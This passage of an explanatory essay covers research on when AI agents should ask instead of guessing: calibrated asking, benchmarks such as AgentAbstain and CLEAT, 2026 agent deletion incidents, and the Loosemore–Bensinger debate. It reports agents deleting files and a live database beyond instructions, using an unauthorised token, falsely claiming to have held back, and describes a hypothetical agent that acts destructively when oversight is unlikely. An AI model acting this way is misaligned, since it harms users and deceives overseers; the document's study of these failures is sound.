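| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen, never ask | 62 | 51 | 0 |
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| Sorting toy food, Simple Set | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| Sorting toy food, never ask | 41 | 38 | 0 |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right action, but it completed tasks at a lower rate because the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes the robot makes while carrying an action out. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks. The sorting robot asked for help in 92% of trials, which would annoy most people who had hoped to leave the job to it.

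The guarantee also counts every error equally. A robot that is right 85% of the time might make all its mistakes with metal bowls. Under Horvitz's rule, the robot would need to be more certain before taking a dangerous action, but the guarantee sets a single error rate for all scenarios.

Option E offers some protection when the intended action is missing from the list, because the person can then describe it, but only if the model gives E enough probability to include it in the set. The 85% figure accounts for such failures only if they are about as common in new scenarios as in the calibration set. If the manager's agent had been calibrated on 400 requests from ordinary weeks, the guarantee would not apply once a lawsuit changed which files were safe to delete.

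Ren and colleagues also assume that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the model names every relevant object. If the robot's vision software labels both bowls only as "bowl", the model cannot detect that one of them is metal.

### QuestBench: finding the missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) studies requests that are missing a fact. In one example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. Written as equations, this is y = x₀ − x₁ and x₁ = 1. The system can't work out y without knowing x₀, so it should ask how many eggs she started with.

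QuestBench defines a problem as a set of variables, the constraints that connect them, the values already known, and a target. The problem is underspecified if the target's value doesn't follow from the constraints and the known values. Several values may be missing, but QuestBench includes only problems that one more value would solve, so each has a definite right question. The model chooses its question from a list. If a problem already gives the number of eggs Janet ate, for example, asking for that number would be wrong.

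In this scheme, ambiguity arises earlier, when a system could turn the same words into different equations. Li and colleagues removed ambiguous problems, so QuestBench doesn't test whether a model notices them.

Some of the tasks need no question. In the planning problems, the model has to find the shortest way to rearrange a set of blocks without knowing where every block starts. If the same plan is shortest for every possible starting arrangement, the right choice is "No questions needed".

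The table gives the percentage of right choices when the models received no worked examples. The last row shows the results for a conventional search program that explores up to ten steps.

| System | Logic | Planning | Maths as equations | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |
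| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| Search program | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 | 100 |

Li and colleagues ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores describe older models. A more lasting result may be that solving a problem and recognizing what information it lacks are partly separate skills. When the researchers kept only the logic problems that a model could solve with all the facts, the model chose the right question about as often as it had across the full set.

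A newer test suggests that this difficulty persists. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models had to estimate how many facts were missing from a logic problem. They wrongly answered "none" only 0.6% of the time, but often got the number wrong and struggled to identify which facts they needed. Users don't normally ask a model to count missing facts, so models would probably overlook gaps more often in ordinary use. The models also tended to get more of the facts they needed when they spread a fixed number of questions over several turns, which is a reason not to ask every question at the start.

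This method detects a missing value only if the system already has a variable for it, so an agent with no variable for legal holds would treat the manager's request as complete.

### Inverse reward design: what the author had in mind

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers a way for a system to notice some cases its designer didn't foresee. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores each route, so that the robot arrives quickly and stays off the grass where it can. She doesn't think of lava, so her formula doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the formula literally can go straight across any lava it meets.

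Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's formula as evidence of what she wants. They assume that she was likely to choose a formula that works well in the places she had in mind:

P(stated formula | true goal) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in the training world)

The training world is the setting Alice designed for. The expected true reward is how well a robot following her formula would do there, judged by her real goal. β is how good a designer the robot assumes she is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer from her formula what goals she might have.

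Suppose the robot considers three possible values for crossing a patch of lava: −10, 0 and +10. The training world had no lava, so the formula would have worked equally well there whichever value is right. Alice's choice of formula therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer one value to another. It does give the robot evidence about grass, because the training world had grass and a formula with the wrong penalty for crossing it would have produced worse routes.

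The researchers compare this to Grice's account of how listeners work out why a speaker chose certain words. But the robot also needs to know which situations Alice had in mind, or it can't tell whether she left out lava because she didn't mind it or because she never thought of it.

### Planning for the worst plausible goal

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still enter it. Suppose reaching the target earns 20 points and each patch of dirt subtracts 1. A short route crosses three patches of dirt and one of lava, and a long route crosses eight patches of dirt.

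| Route | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, across lava | 7 | 17 | 27 | 17 |
| Long, around it | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the short route, because the good and bad possibilities for lava cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot compare the worst result of each route, and the long route scores higher, 12 to 7. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general idea as choosing actions whose reward varies little between the goals the robot considers possible.

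In simulations, the cautious robot mostly avoided lava that its designer had forgotten, while a robot that followed the formula literally often drove into it. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training gave conflicting readings. The robot then headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

It did less well when software first sorted each patch of ground into dirt, grass or target, because lava had to go into one of these categories and sometimes went into "target". An office agent has the same weakness if it sorts files only into "report" and "not a report", because a report under a legal hold then looks like any other. If the agent can see hold tags, and the manager has only dealt with untagged files, it can treat her instruction as no evidence about what to do with a tagged file and leave that file alone.

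Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the possibilities the robot considers must include something close to the true goal. They also point out that the cautious robot avoids good surprises. If the unfamiliar patch were gold, worth +10, the robot would still take the long way round. They propose that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Treating novelty as a reason to ask

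Their proposal suggests a way to handle unforeseen cases. Even if a system can't tell what is wrong, it can notice that something is unfamiliar and ask about it. The manager might not know what the tag means either, but the question would give her a reason to find out.

Almost everything is new in some way, so it is hard to flag only the files that matter. Suppose the drive holds 1,000 old reports, five of which she would want to keep if she knew more about them. A detector that catches four of the five but also flags 5% of the others will raise about 54 alarms, 50 of them false. By the fiftieth, she may be approving them without reading them, as many of the testers in Anthropic's study seem to have done. A stricter detector that flags only 1% of the harmless files would raise about ten false alarms, but it might catch just two of the five.

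Mitsui's experiments show a similar problem with gaps in wording. When a model reviewed a finished program along with its tests and description, it mentioned the gap deliberately left in the description in only four of 30 reviews. When it looked for gaps in the description alone, it found the deliberate one all 30 times, but it listed a median of seven points per review, and only 17.3% of the points concerned that gap. Some of the others may also have been real gaps, but a user would have had to read through them.

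A system can shorten its list of clarifying questions by dropping those whose answers wouldn't change the result. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a system that writes two possible answers to each question and generates three programs for each answer. It runs all six programs on the same set of at least seven inputs and keeps the question only if the two answers lead to programs that behave differently. Because the programs may have bugs, it relies on an output only if at least two of the three programs for that answer agree. The user's answers to the remaining questions will affect the result, though she may not care about the difference.

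The agent can often put off asking about unfamiliar files. It can delete the ordinary reports, leave the unusual ones, and give the manager a single list at the end. This works because keeping a file for another day does little harm. It would work less well for an agent that pays invoices, since holding back every unusual one could mean missing a deadline. If the only record of the legal hold is an email in a lawyer's inbox, the agent will find nothing unusual about the file and delete it with the rest.

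## Why systems that could ask still act on a guess

A system can have good evidence that it may have misunderstood a request and still carry on without asking. If the office manager's agent drafts several deletion lists and finds that they differ, it can identify what to ask her, but that helps only if it asks. In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether models that can detect a problem with a request also do something about it.

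### Models that call a question ambiguous and answer it anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, asked ten models to answer 1,000 trivia questions and, separately, to say whether each question was ambiguous. Of these questions, 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

Most models correctly labelled 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions. When given the same questions to answer, they nearly always answered, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. GPT-4 was an exception because it usually missed the ambiguity, recognising at most 27% of the ambiguous questions.

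The researchers also gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. Average accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked even fewer clarifying questions. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages made the ambiguous questions look answerable. A passage about the 1982 film contains the name of the actress who played Annie, but it doesn't show whether the user meant that film.

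The gap between noticing ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. The models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their correct labels may come from a habit of saying "ambiguous". The other test prompted the models for an answer, which discourages questions. The models are also old, and none is newer than GPT-4.1.

Guessing may have been reasonable, since a user can correct a trivia answer in one sentence. It matters whether the answer shows which film the model assumed, as "Aileen Quinn, in the 1982 film" does and "Aileen Quinn" alone doesn't. Su and Cardie categorize both simply as answers.

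### Acting on a task that reads "xxxx"

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs in three text-based simulations: a home (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). They replaced the task description with "xxxx". The model could still see its earlier actions, the current situation and the instructions for using the simulation. They prompted it to choose an action or ask the user a question.

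Five models each responded ten times to every moment. The table shows how often they acted without asking what the task was.

| Model | ALFWorld (%) | ScienceWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

Models asked much less often when the context suggested an obvious next step. For example, an agent in ALFWorld that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe can open the safe, but one that has only picked up the phone still has to choose where to go. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of its ALFWorld responses when the context suggested a next step, but in only 28.9% when it had a choice to make. The user's goal was equally unclear in both situations. The model seems to have asked mainly when it had no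 obvious next step, which is a poor guide to when a person needs to be consulted. Once the manager's agent has opened a folder and selected the files, deleting them is the obvious next step.

Some models pointed out that the task was missing and acted anyway. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions. A second model graded the responses and judged that all 920 actions depended on what the user wanted. In another run, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the goal. It then took its own earlier selection of grey curtains as evidence that the user required grey, reasoning that it would not have clicked grey otherwise, and bought them.

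GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the missing task in fewer than 3% of the responses in which it acted. But it typically returned only about 100 characters of analysis, so this is weak evidence of whether it had noticed the task was missing. Requesting analysis had no consistent effect on how often models asked about the task. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to return only its final choice, it asked more often in ALFWorld (27.3% of the time instead of 18.7%) but about equally often in ScienceWorld. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked less often in ALFWorld under the same instruction. In the tests of REVOIR, one model asked very few questions when it had more time to reason.

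Acting was sometimes reasonable in these tests. Opening a drawer is usually harmless and may reveal something useful. The earlier actions had also served a real task, so continuing them was fairly likely to be right. Buying something is harder to justify, because a sensible agent would first find out what the user was shopping for.

### Agents that have been told to ask

One obvious remedy is to tell the agent to ask. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) instructed coding agents to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. They made three defective versions of each of 750 programming problems: one with the goal removed, one with constraints removed, and one with a precise term replaced by a vague one, such as "organize the list" for "sort the list".

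The agents did especially badly with vague terms. When Li and colleagues examined those failures, they found three patterns:

- **Guessing silently.** The agent wrote code for the likeliest meaning. When the request was to "organize" a list by ID, CodeLlama-70B sorted it in ascending order without asking.
- **Asking a question too general to help.** An example is "Can you provide more details?"
- **Inventing a constraint.** The agent announced something like "I will assume the data is sorted" and carried on.

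The researchers give no counts, but report that silent guessing was the most common failure when agents had only one reply.

An agent that asks a general question may learn nothing and still have to guess. ClarEval's simulated user supplies a missing detail only if the agent asks about it. Otherwise, the simulated user replies that it has no specific requirements and that the agent should follow standard practice. A real manager might volunteer more, but if the agent asks "Can you provide more details?", she has to work out what information the agent is missing. She can answer a specific question, such as "Should I delete the incident reports too?", in a second.

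ClarEval counts a stated assumption as a failure, although it at least gives the user a chance to object.

The agents varied widely in how much they learned by asking. In conversations of several turns, GPT5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing details and CodeLlama-70B obtained 39%. In a separate test, GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems with full information but only 9% of the defective versions, from which researchers had deliberately removed information that a programmer would need. The drop would probably be smaller for ordinary requests.

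### Holding back only when necessary

An agent that questioned every request would score well on a test that contained only defective requests. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. In the other, a problem such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a failing tool makes it wrong to proceed, so the agent should refuse or ask. It earns credit only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. Choosing at random whether to act would score at most 25%.

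Each pair had a task that models should carry out and a defective version on which they should hold back. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1% of the defective ones. Only Opus 4.7 did better on the defective tasks (79.0%) than on the others (76.5%). Models that could do a task were no more likely to hold back on its defective version, so improving an agent's general ability may not fix the problem.

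For tasks where the agent should have held back, Liu and colleagues sorted the results by what the agent did and what it told the user. On tasks that asked only for information, the reply itself determined the result.

| What the agent did | What it told the user | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | It refused or asked a question | 59.9 |
| Held back | It gave no clear refusal or question | 17.8 |
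| Went ahead | It presented the work as done | 19.7 |
| Went ahead | It claimed to have held back | 2.6 |

An agent that stops without explanation does no damage, but the manager may not realise it is waiting for her. The false claims were rare but more worrying, because she would have no reason to check for damage.

Under Horvitz's rule, agents should be more careful when a mistake is harder to undo, but these agents showed little sign of this. They held back correctly in 58.5% of tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email, and in 61.8% of tasks that only involved finding information. Some of the changes may have been easy to reverse, but not all. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they mentioned the contradiction. If they had checked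 the instructions for the new booking first, they could have asked about the contradiction before cancelling.

Some problems appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the relevant information from a tool and went ahead anyway. It may not have understood the information, but in one run, GPT-5.4 quoted the label "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content.

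Models did best when they lacked a necessary tool, getting both tasks right in 67% of those pairs, and worst when two sources of evidence conflicted, getting both right in 28%. This fits the pattern in ALFWorld. An agent can't continue without the tool, but it can pick one of two conflicting sources and carry on.

### Why training may favour a guess

Developers train chat models partly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Suppose a rater sees the question "Who played Annie?" and two replies, one naming the star of the 1982 film and the other asking which film the user means. If the rater looks only at that turn, the first reply seems complete, while the second gives no information. A model trained on many such judgements would learn to answer rather than ask.

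Su and Cardie give a similar but more general explanation. They argue that training rewards replies that people rate as helpful, so it does little to encourage expressions of doubt if raters don't reward them. They didn't test this by training a model in a different way.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2025), Zhang, Knox and Choi proposed judging a reply by the conversation that follows it. In the Annie example, a simulated user who wants the 2014 film would get the right name after answering a clarifying question, but the wrong one if the system guessed. CollabLLM, which Wu, Galley and colleagues introduced the same year, also includes later turns in the reward.

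With this method, as with REVOIR, a guess can score higher than a question if the user corrects wrong answers. So the simulated user has to notice mistakes about as often as real people do. Someone who doesn't know who played Annie may well accept the name from the wrong film.

Agents also learn by imitating recordings of completed tasks. Liu, Lin and colleagues think this may explain why agents keep acting when they have no task. Suppose a recording shows a shopper choosing a colour and a size and then buying the item. A model can learn to predict the purchase by checking the item against the request, or from the pattern that a purchase usually follows these choices. The second method fits the recording equally well but doesn't require the model to use the request.

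The researchers trained seven openly available models on complete recordings. As training went on, the models gave less attention, meaning the weight a model places on each part of its input, to the words of the task and more to the current situation. Because attention is only a rough guide to what affects a model's choices, the researchers also replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models repeated the wrong action more often as training progressed.

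Getting a model to restate the task first didn't solve this. One model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Similarly, a model that can label a question ambiguous doesn't necessarily ask about it.

The researchers' remedy compares how hard the recorded response is to predict under the real task and under a similar but different one:

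ratio = prediction error with the different task ÷ prediction error with the real task

A high ratio means that the model's predictions depend on the task. Training penalizes the model if the ratio falls below its starting value. This penalty raised the average success of Qwen3-8B on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%. That result measures how well the model follows a stated request, so it doesn't show whether the model would ask about a missing one. The experiments also used fairly small models, so they can't establish why GPT-5.6 Sol behaved as it did.

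### CLEAT: comparing asking with not asking

Judging a question by how the conversation turns out has a weakness: the agent might have done just as well without asking. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, a method published in October 2026, address this by running the same conversation both ways. From one point in a simulated conversation, with the user's hidden goal fixed, some runs begin with a particular question. In the others, the agent continues as it normally would, and may still ask a question of its own. The value of the question is the difference between the average results:

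value of asking = average result when the agent asks − average result when it continues normally

Suppose the manager's agent scores 0.4 and 0.6 in two runs where it continues normally, and 0.7 and 0.9 in two runs where it first asks about incident reports. The averages are 0.5 and 0.8, so the question is worth the difference, 0.3.

Standard value-of-information calculations assume that the agent will make the best use of the answer to its question. CLEAT instead measures what a particular agent does with the answer. A question has no value if the agent ignores the answer, however informative it is. The model that always asked in REVOIR's kitchen tests may have ignored many of the answers it received.

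A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict the value of each question, while the agent learns from the same runs. When the system is in use, the controller chooses the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero. The researchers keep measuring the values during training because the agent's ability to use answers changes. When they stopped updating the controller during training, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

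Tests of the method used Qwen3-4B and IN3, a collection of complete and incomplete instructions. An agent judges correctly if it asks about an incomplete instruction or goes ahead with a complete one. "Details recovered" is the share of missing details that the agent obtained, weighted by importance.

| Training method | Judgement correct (%) | Details recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 65.7 | 54.3 |
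| Reward for task results alone | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| CollabLLM, adapted to this model | 67.9 | 56.4 |
| Imitating demonstrations | 77.5 | 63.2 |
| CLEAT | 84.0 | 67.6 |

CLEAT asked about 85.6% of the incomplete instructions. Needless questions count as mistakes, so its higher judgement score suggests that it didn't simply ask about everything. Rewarding only task results made almost no difference to judgement, which supports comparing runs with and without a question. Imitation helped considerably, so learning from recordings doesn't have to discourage questions. Huang and colleagues adapted CollabLLM themselves, so its result may not reflect how well the original works.

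CLEAT still missed about a third of the details, weighted by importance. Another language model played the users, and asking a question lowered the score only if the test included a penalty for it. The method could therefore produce an agent that asks more questions than a busy manager would tolerate. It also requires restarting a conversation several times from the same point with the same goal, which is easy in a simulation but not with a person.

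### Would a question have prevented these deletions?

Better training would help most when an agent isn't sure what someone meant, but that uncertainty doesn't seem to have been the main problem in four well-known incidents from 2026.

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails anyway. According to Yue, her inbox was so large that the software had to condense the agent's record of the conversation, and the condensed version left out her instruction to wait. A clarifying question would have added nothing, since she had already told the agent to check with her. Software that blocked any deletion she hadn't approved would have worked even with that instruction missing.

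A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent ran into a problem with its credentials while working on a test system. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token found in an unrelated file. Asking for confirmation would probably have helped, because Crane hadn't asked it to delete anything. But if the agent had described the volume as part of the test system, as it apparently believed, he might have said yes.

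The agent that deleted 48,218 files through folder links was also wrong about the facts, because it missed that the old test folder led to the live files. It needed to check the folder for links before emptying it, rather than ask the developer what he meant.

William Baude, the law professor who lost his lecture notes, had only asked the agent to renumber pages, and no sensible reading of that request includes deleting the notes. If the agent detected that a step would delete them, it could have asked for confirmation. Otherwise, any request for approval would probably have sounded harmless.

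The four incidents involved a forgotten rule and at least two false beliefs about files, but no clear case of a misread instruction. Four incidents are too few to show how common each cause is, and an agent that misreads a request and formats a report the wrong way is unlikely to make the news.

An agent's explanation of why it acted on a guess may be wrong. A language model produces the explanation from the text it has been given, including the user's complaint, and may have no reliable record of what led to the action. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system and hadn't checked, which may be true. Yue's agent told her that it remembered her rule and had broken it, but her own explanation was that the rule had disappeared from the agent's record. In 115 of the AgentAbstain runs, agents claimed to have held back when they hadn't. A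 log of an agent's commands and the text it had received is better evidence. In Yue's case, it could show whether her rule was still there when the deletions began.

The PocketOS agent also used a token that nobody had given it for that job. In October 2026, agents were reported to exceed their authority 19.2% of the time, a figure that probably comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). This benchmark separately records whether an agent finished a task and whether it did something the user hadn't authorised. In one task, a user wants to send performance dates to a booking agent. The violation is sending a full export of the user's records, including unreleased recordings, guest lists and venue access codes.

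Even with the limit spelled out, a human reviewer and the AI judge disagreed about a borderline case. One agent sent the dates along with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human thought the extra details went beyond the request, while the AI judge accepted them as context. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both reviewed. A rate measured this way describes behaviour on the benchmark's tasks, which may differ from everyday work, and it doesn't show whether an agent misjudged its authority or recognised the limit and ignored it.

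## Whether a machine that understands what was meant will do it or ask

An agent can exceed its authority because it misjudges what the user wants, or because nothing in its design makes it act on the user's wishes even when it judges them correctly. Better language skills would prevent many misjudgements, but people have argued for years about whether a machine that understands an instruction will therefore do what the person meant, or ask.

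Much of that argument starts from the Outcome Pump, the imaginary device that gets a man's mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up. The device has no mind. Yudkowsky describes it as a tiny time machine that resets time unless it gets an acceptable outcome, and the user sets how likely a reset is after each outcome. If heads leads to a reset 99% of the time and tails only 1% of the time, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. In general:

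new probability of an outcome ∝ ordinary probability × (1 − probability of a reset)

The man makes a reset less likely the further his mother gets from the centre of the building. Suppose a firefighter would ordinarily have a one in ten chance of rescuing her, and an exploding gas main would have a one in a million chance of throwing her much further. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if it is more than 100,000 times as likely to avoid a reset. With these figures, the machine would probably save her if the preference for distance were mild, but would kill her if it were extreme.

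The device also has a Regret Button, and it strongly avoids any outcome in which the user presses it. The button does not ensure that the man's own judgement decides, because in the story a burning beam crushes him before he can reach it. A confirmation request has the same weakness if the system treats the absence of a "no" as approval, as DWIM did when a user had gone for coffee.

The man wants his mother alive, but he also cares whether she is burned or terrified, and he would accept the family dog's death to save her, but not a stranger's. Yudkowsky argues that a genie would be safe only if it shared all the man's standards of judgement, and then the man could simply tell it to do what he should wish for. Yudkowsky exempts genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. An agent that can only move files to a recoverable trash folder doesn't need to share all the office manager's standards.

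"Sharing" someone's standards could mean knowing them or acting on them. The Outcome Pump does neither, but a more intelligent machine might know them perfectly well.

### Loosemore's case that a clever machine would check

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that stories about brilliant but literal machines contradict themselves. His main example comes from Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2012 that a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore's argument, including a step he added in a longer version, runs as follows:

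1. To force the drip on everyone, the machine must be intelligent enough to overcome all human resistance.
2. A machine that intelligent knows it can be wrong. Its abstract concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
3. When the programmers object that they never intended this, the machine has strong evidence of an error in its reasoning or design.
4. It can dismiss that evidence only by treating its conclusions as beyond doubt, which contradicts what it knows about itself.
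5. A machine that ignored such evidence would have done so throughout its development, and would never have become so intelligent.

Loosemore calls the assumption in the fourth step the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks a machine built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. The new design would weigh many weak constraints together, as he believes human minds do, instead of pursuing one explicit goal.

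Loosemore also proposes "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good in 2011, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why the machine wouldn't check with them first. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the longer version, he says that Yudkowsky has put efficiency above every other rule without saying so, and that a designer could easily rank it lower.

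They seem to be describing different machines. If a machine must get permission before it acts, the rule also covers rewiring, provided the machine classifies rewiring as an action. Yudkowsky's machine has no such rule. It tries to raise a score, and asking is only one way to do that. Similarly, an agent that may not delete anything without the manager's approval differs from one that earns points each time she approves. The second agent could learn to describe deletions in whatever way gets her approval.

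### Bensinger's reply: knowing isn't aiming

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had answered an earlier statement of Loosemore's view in the essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" (2013). He agreed that a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, would understand what people meant. But he argued that it would use that knowledge to pursue whatever goal it had, and that understanding a different goal would give it no reason to switch.

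Matthew Barnett quotes the central passage in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). The programmers have to write the first version of the machine's goal before they or the machine fully understand human values. Telling the machine to adopt better values later doesn't solve the problem, because the programmers still have to write that instruction in a form the early machine can follow. If they define "better" slightly wrongly, the machine will become very good at achieving the wrong goal.

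Readers of Loosemore's essay made a similar objection. One reader imagined programmers who try to define benevolence in code and produce a rule called B001, when people use the word to mean B002. A machine built to maximise B001 could work out that its makers would have preferred B002, but the reader asked why discovering this would make it change its goal. Loosemore replied that this only repeated the position his paper had refuted.

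*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, another reply to Loosemore, identifies a gap in his argument. A machine can accept that any of its beliefs may be wrong and still pursue a mistaken goal, because a goal isn't a belief that evidence could disprove. If the Nanny's goal is to make human brains resemble certain examples, it can learn something true about the programmers from their protests, but not that the brains fail to resemble the examples.

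MIRI's own research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, compares the machine to a person who learns that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to children, but doesn't conclude that contraception is abhorrent. The comparison is imperfect because evolution had no intentions to explain, whereas programmers do and can object while the machine is still under development.

### Trying both arguments on the shared drive

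Suppose a developer builds an agent to tidy drives and scores it by how much space it frees, because tidier drives usually have more room. A manager tells it to delete the old reports. Deleting only the drafts would please her and free 20 gigabytes. Deleting every report would free 500 gigabytes, but the agent correctly predicts that this would horrify her.

Loosemore's argument works well if the agent wants to delete everything because it thinks the final versions are duplicates. The manager's objection is evidence that this belief is wrong, and a capable agent would check the files. But if the agent has no false beliefs and its goal really is free space, her horror isn't evidence of a mistake. The fifth step of his argument doesn't help either, because the agent hasn't ignored any evidence and so could have been competent all along.

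Her reaction may still affect what the agent does. Suppose that if she notices the mass deletion, she will restore everything from a backup, so that the agent frees no space at all. Let q be the probability that she notices:

expected space from deleting everything = 500 × (1 − q)

If q is 0.98, deleting everything frees 10 gigabytes on average, so the agent does better by deleting only the drafts. If q falls to 0.9 because the manager is on holiday, the average rises to 50 gigabytes and the agent deletes everything. The agent switches at q = 0.96. Above that, an observer would see an agent that understands the manager and respects her wishes. It might even ask her which other folders she would be happy to lose, since her permission would free more space.

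Suppose the developer succeeds in giving the agent the goal of doing what the manager meant. Her objection to a plan would then be direct evidence about whether it meets the goal, and asking her would be useful whenever the agent was unsure. Loosemore's prediction would be right for this agent. He thinks building it takes ordinary competence, and compares a designer who leaves out empathy to an engineer who builds a bridge from materials that can't hold a person's weight. Bensinger thinks the hard part is getting this goal into the machine. Loosemore's argument doesn't show how to do this, because it starts from a machine that already treats its makers' objections as a reason to stop.

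### Six levels of doing what someone means

An agent that aims to do what the manager meant still needs to know how much "meant" covers. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, from an online reference work on AI alignment and mathematics, describes six levels of understanding, using the example of telling a machine to cure a patient's cancer. At the lowest level, the user might have to veto plans that remove the cancer but kill the patient. The table applies the levels to the manager.

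| Level | What the system takes into account | What a question can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding of intentions | The task alone | Whether she accepts each side effect it lists |
| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | Things people generally care about | Whether a plan without the obvious harms suits her |
| Do What You Know I Understood | What she expects to happen | Whether she accepts losing 214 files when she expected a dozen |
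| Do What I Know I Mean | What she wants, predicted from a model of human psychology | Which of several things she knowingly wants |
| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | What she would want if she knew more | Whether a new fact, such as the legal hold, changes her mind |
| Extrapolated volition | What she would want if she were as intelligent as the machine | Very little directly, since she hasn't formed that view |

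Up to the fourth level, the manager already has the answer, or can give it once she sees the plan. At the fifth level, a question is useful only if it includes the fact she is missing, such as the legal hold. Arbital recommends a warning here, unless the system's model of the user is very trustworthy. Without one, the system would be acting on its guess about what she would have said.

Asking is riskier at the top of the table. To find out what the manager would think after long reflection, the machine might have to take her through arguments she has never heard. A machine that argues much better than she does could get her to agree to nearly anything, so her answer might show only how persuasive the machine was. Arbital warns that even asking whether she finds an argument valid could expose her to something harmful.

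Arbital also describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", in which the machine is nearly always right and the user stops checking. A machine that guesses correctly 99% of the time makes about ten mistakes in 1,000 requests. At 99.999999%, the other figure Arbital mentions, it makes about one in 100 million.

The hierarchy doesn't guarantee that a system with a better model of the manager will use it for her benefit. One risk Arbital lists is that an accurate psychological model would make it easier for a system to deceive people if something else in the system goes wrong. The free-space agent, for example, could use such a model to predict when the manager won't notice a deletion. Arbital suggests it may be safer to use the model only to flag problems in plans that another process has produced. Anthropic's auto mode divides the work similarly.

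### Barnett's challenge after GPT-4

When Bensinger wrote his essay, no machine could reliably follow an ordinary conversation. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people intended rather than what they literally said. In October of that year, Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should conclude one part of the problem was easier than they had claimed.

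Barnett was writing about what MIRI called value identification, which he took to mean producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He didn't accuse MIRI of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. A machine may understand values without providing such a function, since it could lie or stay silent, but GPT-4 gives its judgements to anyone who asks. Barnett thought later models could serve as an adequate "human value function", leaving the separate problem of getting a machine to pursue what the function rates highly.

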